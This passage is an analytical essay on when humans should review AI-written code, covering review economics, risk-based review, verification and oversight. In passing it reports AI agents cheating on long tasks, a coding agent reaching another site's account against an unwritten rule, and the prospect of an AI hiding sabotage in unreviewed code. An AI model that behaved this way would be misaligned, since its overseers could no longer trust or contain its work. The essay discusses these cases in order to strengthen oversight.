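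A review saves more than it costs, on average, when pdL > C, where p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, d is the chance that a reader would find it, L is the loss the defect would cause if missed, and C is the cost of reading. Suppose a review costs $100, 5% of changes contain a serious defect, and readers find 30% of those defects. A review then prevents a loss 1.5% of the time, so it breaks even when that loss is $100/0.015, or about $6,700.

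The estimate of p, the probability that a change contains a serious defect, should include only defects that cheaper checks would miss. An AI review from Anthropic's Code Review service costs $15–25, according to Mesa's *Stop reviewing cold code*. If 5% of changes had a serious defect and a $20 AI review found half of them, the review would break even at a loss of $800 per defect. Serious defects would remain in 2.5% of changes, so adding a $100 human review that caught 30% of them would break even only at a loss of about $13,300. If the AI had found the easy defects and a person could spot only 15% of the rest, the human review would break even at about $26,700.

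Some changes can also be worth reading even when the average change is not. Suppose again that one of the shop's changes in 10,000 exposes customer data, and that an exposure costs $2 million. Reading a typical change costs $100 and prevents $60 of expected loss. But if all the exposures come from the 5% of changes that touch customer data, reading one of those prevents $1,200. With 37,500 changes a year, the shop could prevent the same $2.25 million in losses by spending $3.75 million to read everything or $187,500 to read only the risky 5%. Either way, readers would miss 70% of the exposures, between two and three a year, so the shop would also need an automatic test for them.

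### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each shop's loss as separate from the others'. If 10,000 shops use a model that tends to leave out the same login check, an attacker who notices the pattern can try all of them. An insurer that could pay for ten unrelated leaks a year might go bankrupt if 3,000 happened in a week. Someone who reads the code and finds the fault can warn the other shops, so the review is worth far more to all of them together than to the one that paid for it. Each shop therefore has a reason to leave the review to others.

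Expected loss is a poor guide to irreversible harm. By this measure, a certain loss of $1,000 counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion, although a shop could survive only the first loss. No payment can undo a patient's death from a faulty medical pump.

Often nobody knows p or d. A team could estimate p by closely reading a random sample of changes. But suppose readers find 30% of serious defects, and they find none in 1,000 changes. The team can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of changes contain a serious defect, and the reading would have cost $100,000. For rare disasters, no affordable sample is large enough. The team could estimate d by planting faults and counting how many the readers find, though real faults may be harder to spot.

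A review that finds no defects can still help later, because the reviewer will understand the code when something breaks. If that understanding is worth $40, the break-even loss in the first example falls from $6,700 to $4,000. Companies can't easily measure this benefit, so a company that counts only defects will probably treat it as zero.

### Controlling outcomes and context

Some engineers would rather control what the agent knows and what the finished program does than read the code in between. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, published five steps of AI adoption, which rentierdigital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* summarises:

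| Step | What people do |
| --- | --- |
| 0. Gated | Keep AI away from anything important |
| 1. Assisted | Work with one agent and make every decision |
| 2. Parallel | Run about five to ten agents, each on its own copy of the code |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Handle exceptions while agents review each other's work |
| 4. AI-native | Give 1,000 or more agents their aims and judge the outcomes |

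Cherny placed Anthropic on step 3 and himself on step 4. By June he had gone eight months without writing code by hand, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*. When something goes wrong at step 3, the team asks what context the model lacked instead of whether anyone read the code. The best argument for the position is that correcting a diff improves one change, while writing down the missing rule or adding a test may improve thousands of later ones. Cherny also warns teams to confirm that their checks work before they move up a step.

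Osmani (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that such checks let people delegate more. The team uses end-to-end tests, which run a whole program the way a customer would, and property tests, which try a general rule on many inputs. A property test for the shop might check that no refund exceeds the price paid. Differential tests run two versions of a program and compare the results.

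Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without letting more faults reach users. Agents look for bugs in each pull request, other agents vote on the findings, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Anthropic's employees try new features before customers get them.

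From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is evidence that a team can cut human review without immediate chaos. But doubling the merges and cutting the revert share by 40% would still mean 20% more reverts. Revert counts also miss faults that nobody noticed or that the team fixed in a later change, and there was no comparison group.

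All these reviewers are Claude, so they may share blind spots. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) covers five weeks of personal logs, including 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found serious bugs, including one that let a user read other people's files. These figures are rough because 12 of the 29 came from a single large pull request, and some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude may never have seen some of the bugs. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

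rentierdigital objects that someone who steers by intent can't spot a mistake in a diff they never see. The blog describes a set of websites whose Google accounts had to stay separate, a rule nobody had written down. Claude Code found a quicker way to finish a task by going through another site's account. However, rentierdigital thinks any reviewer would have approved the change, because the code was clean and the rule wasn't in it. The blog recommends writing such rules down, which is also Cherny's remedy.

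Anthropic says nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). The same was probably true of most large programs before AI. It matters more whether someone understands each important part.

### Matching review to risk

Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* recommends deciding how closely to review a change by its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage would spread if the change were wrong. The site's author lets an agent merge its own edits to marketing text because anyone can fix a typo in five minutes.

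ezyang, in *Vibe Coding Design Study*, lists signs of high stakes: a program deletes things, runs automatically, has many users, or handles money, private data or lives. Stakes are lower if the program is for personal use, its output is easy to check, and people can easily go back to an old version. Many programs have some features of each. ezyang's example is tlparse, which turns log files into web pages. It has no side effects, but engineers across Meta rely on it and receive new versions automatically. Rather than read more, ezyang suggests lowering the stakes, for example by letting users choose their version and keeping experimental features separate.

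Risk also depends on how well people can check and undo a change. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) asks how quickly people would learn that an agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove it right. By these standards, it may be reasonable to give an agent more autonomy in rewriting a payment program with strong tests and easy rollback than in a documentation task with no agreed source of correct answers.

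Aaron Stannard rarely reads the code of ShellSyntaxTree, a program that his AI assistant Netclaw uses to break computer commands into parts. Netclaw then decides whether the user has already approved such a command, so an error could let an unapproved one run. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, gives three conditions that make this reasonable:

- The program has a narrow mission. ShellSyntaxTree doesn't judge whether a command is safe, and it warns Netclaw when a command is too complex to analyse.
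- Verification is cheap. The program can work through thousands of example commands in under a minute, and the team compares the results with the expected ones.
- Feedback is fast. Stannard also runs Netclaw, so he can find new failures within a day or two and add them to the tests.

He thinks most projects don't meet these conditions and that people should read most AI-written code. Applications for the public, such as the shop's software, take a lot of work to verify because they hold personal data and connect to other systems. Even ShellSyntaxTree may be less safe than its tests suggest, because the tests are based on ordinary commands, while an attacker would look for an unusual one that the program misreads.

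*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) argues that review should adapt to risk, because reading every line would limit agents to the speed of human reviewers. For a high-risk change, a team might require independent security checks, tests written by people, approval from whoever is responsible for that code, and a trial release to a few users. A documentation change would need much less. Bhati calls the full cost of checking AI's work, including repairs and faults that reach customers, the "Verification Tax".

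This approach depends on someone recognizing the risky changes. The refund page might have looked harmless because it only displayed information. A team can reduce the chance of missing a risky change by classifying changes by what the code can reach, such as customer records, rather than by what the agent says the change is for. It can also have people read a few randomly chosen changes that were classified as safe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving agents more authority one step at a time within each kind of action, and not treating success at one kind as evidence about another.

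### Requiring human understanding

Others think people should understand the code wherever errors are serious and hard to detect, and they worry most about AI development and safety research. Suppose a company uses a test program to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and a fault in that program could lead to $10 billion of harm. If experts spend $10,000 reading the code and have a 30% chance of finding such a fault if it exists, the review is worth its cost when the chance of a fault is above one in 300,000. Hardly any team could show that the chance is lower.

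Supporters of this position add that the usual substitutes for reading code are weakest here. Iteration might reveal a mistake only after a dangerous model is in use. METR found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, and many research projects take far longer. An AI system that secretly worked against its developers could hide sabotage in the same gaps that now produce accidental errors. On this view, people who want to rely on automatic checks must first show that the checks work.

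A model's behavior comes from its training, and nobody can predict it by reading the training code. Researchers learn about it through experiments, so someone still needs to know whether the code for those experiments measured what the researchers intended.

The volume of code is a more practical objection. Wang reports that more than 30,000 changes a day went into Anthropic's main code base in September. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take 1,250 people working eight-hour days. Supporters therefore concentrate on the most important code and suggest using design reviews to check whether teams can explain it. This brings them close to risk-based review, except that when nobody knows the risk, they would keep reading until there was good evidence that people could stop.

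### Intervening, contesting and changing suppliers

The shop's AI provider might suspend the shop's account during the Christmas sale, or double its prices. If only that provider's agents can work on the program, the shop has little choice but to wait or pay. Bhati cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, but doesn't think this is inevitable.

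This doesn't mean people must read every change. Another company's agent can read the code too, so the shop mainly needs readable code and its own copies of the specifications and tests. It could use another company's agent for a few real changes every quarter to find out whether switching would work. Someone would still have to judge the new agent's work, and in an emergency an engineer who knows the program could do that much faster.

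People also need to be able to contest a program's decisions. The customer with the late coat needs someone who can find out why the program refused her refund and can overrule it. A support worker with a clear page of rules and permission to refund her may help her more than an engineer who has read all the code. But if the rules on that page count the 30 days from delivery and the program counts them from the order, somebody has to be able to discover the difference.

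### Preserving skill

If engineers stop reading code, they may lose the ability to judge it. ezyang points out that someone can skip the details of AI-written code only if they know how it should work at a high level. New engineers may never acquire that knowledge. A company can save money by hiring experienced engineers instead of training new ones, but if every company does this, there will eventually be few experienced engineers to hire.

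Losing some coding skills may be acceptable, since people have given up skills before, such as writing machine code, and got more done. Stannard says he would never have built ShellSyntaxTree if he had needed to learn the full grammar of its two command languages. Reading changes may also do little to preserve skill, since a reviewer can follow an agent's solution without being able to produce one. Companies that want to keep skills might do better to have engineers solve some problems without an agent and explain the result to a colleague. The case for keeping skills is stronger where failures are rare and serious, because ordinary work gives people little practice at handling such failures.

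### Reading as a speed limit

AI companies increasingly use agents to build the next generation of AI. If people had to understand the code first, development could go only as fast as they could follow it. Bhati treats this limit as a reason not to read every line. Supporters of the third position see it as a benefit, because it would give people time to notice problems before the next, more capable system arrived.

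A company that accepts this limit alone may fall behind one that doesn't. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026), a talk about huge projects done in weeks delights conference visitors, who hope it will persuade their engineers to ship code without reading it. But the speaker's colleagues told Majors that some teams were still cleaning up months later. People under this competitive pressure can overestimate what they gain by not reading the code.

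It is also unclear how much reading code slows AI development. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Review is one of several possible reasons for the gap. AI development also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. A limit on computing power or releases would slow development more directly than a promise that engineers had read the code, and outsiders could verify it more easily.

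Under pressure, engineers may also approve changes without reading them properly. Critics call this theatre, and there is some evidence for it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* acknowledges that many pull requests are only skimmed. Before Anthropic introduced AI review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, compared with 54% afterwards. However, a change without comments may have been fine, and Anthropic sells the AI reviewer. Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, cites a study in which reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% as they saw more AI-written pull requests, while they left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Better code could explain both changes, but pull requests also waited more than three times as long, which suggests that the reviewers were overloaded.

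If reviewers approve changes without really reading them, requiring their approval slows development slightly and adds almost no understanding. It also produces the responsibility vacuum, in which the person with the authority to approve a change had no time to understand it. Critics are right that teams should drop such approvals, which would give engineers more time to read the changes that could do serious damage.

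### Delegating parts of control

People don't have to hand over all of these powers at once. The healthcare operator couldn't read code, but she decided what went into production and kept her agents away from production data. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organizing software work around agents, different people approve a short text at each stage. For merging, the table also draws on Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*.

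| Stage | What the person considers | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | What the program is for and what it must not do | Product owner |
| Specification | Whether it solves the problem, and any conflicts the agent has flagged | Product owner |
| Plan | Which files will change, in what order, and which tests will prove the result | Engineer, or a technical lead for riskier work |
| Merge | Whether the change fits the plan and the risk is acceptable | Person responsible for that code |

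The playbook keeps human code review for regulated and critical code. Its sample intent document, for a web page where insurance customers check their claims, has constraints that rule out new personal data on the page and require the existing login system. If someone had written those two constraints for the shop's refund page, the agent would have had clear instructions to protect customers' details, and a tester would have known what to check.

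Delegating a task is safest if people can tell from independent evidence whether the agent did it well, and can take the task back. An agent can write the tests, but if it also decides which ones count and reports the results, people can no longer judge its work independently. Agents can also watch for failures, as long as a person can still stop the program even if the agent detects nothing wrong.

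Any power people keep has to work in practice. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that stops the change. A team can test its gate by rejecting a harmless change and seeing whether it goes into use anyway. Limits on access work even when nobody is paying attention. The refund page, for instance, couldn't have displayed addresses if its code had been unable to read them. Anthropic describes using hard limits on access and identity to contain damage in its own software development, and putting people where their judgment has the most effect.

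### Who pays for review

A programmer can use an agent to produce a large change in ten minutes, and a colleague may then need two hours to understand it. The programmer gets credit for the feature, while the colleague falls behind on their own work. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) reports hearing repeated complaints from reviewers who have to take responsibility for code that colleagues accepted without thinking. Some of these complaints may be ordinary irritation, because team conflicts tend to show up in review.

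For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. Respondents generally didn't reject a pull request merely because AI had written it. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when these are missing. The survey records what people say they do, which may differ from what they do when many pull requests are waiting.

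Teams can move some of this burden back to the author. Cate experimented with an automatic gate that a pull request must pass before it goes to a human reviewer. A team could also limit how many unreviewed changes each author may have open, or have authors explain their changes in person. Managers should count the time people spend repairing bad code as well as reviewing it, as the Claude Code team does. Otherwise a company may think it has saved time when the work has only moved to another team.

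Customers may bear the largest cost without having any say. In the shop's calculation, an exposure cost $2 million, or $50 for each of 40,000 customers. If the shop expects to pay only a tenth of that and the customers bear the rest, reading one of the risky changes saves it $120, barely more than the review costs, instead of $1,200. Liability law can make the shop count the full loss, but only if customers can find out what happened and win a claim.

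Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, can protect their time by turning strangers away. In a study summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, of which 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. In another, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some of the rejected changes were presumably bad. But many programmers first learn a project by contributing a small change, so maintainers who turn strangers away may later have fewer people who understand the code.
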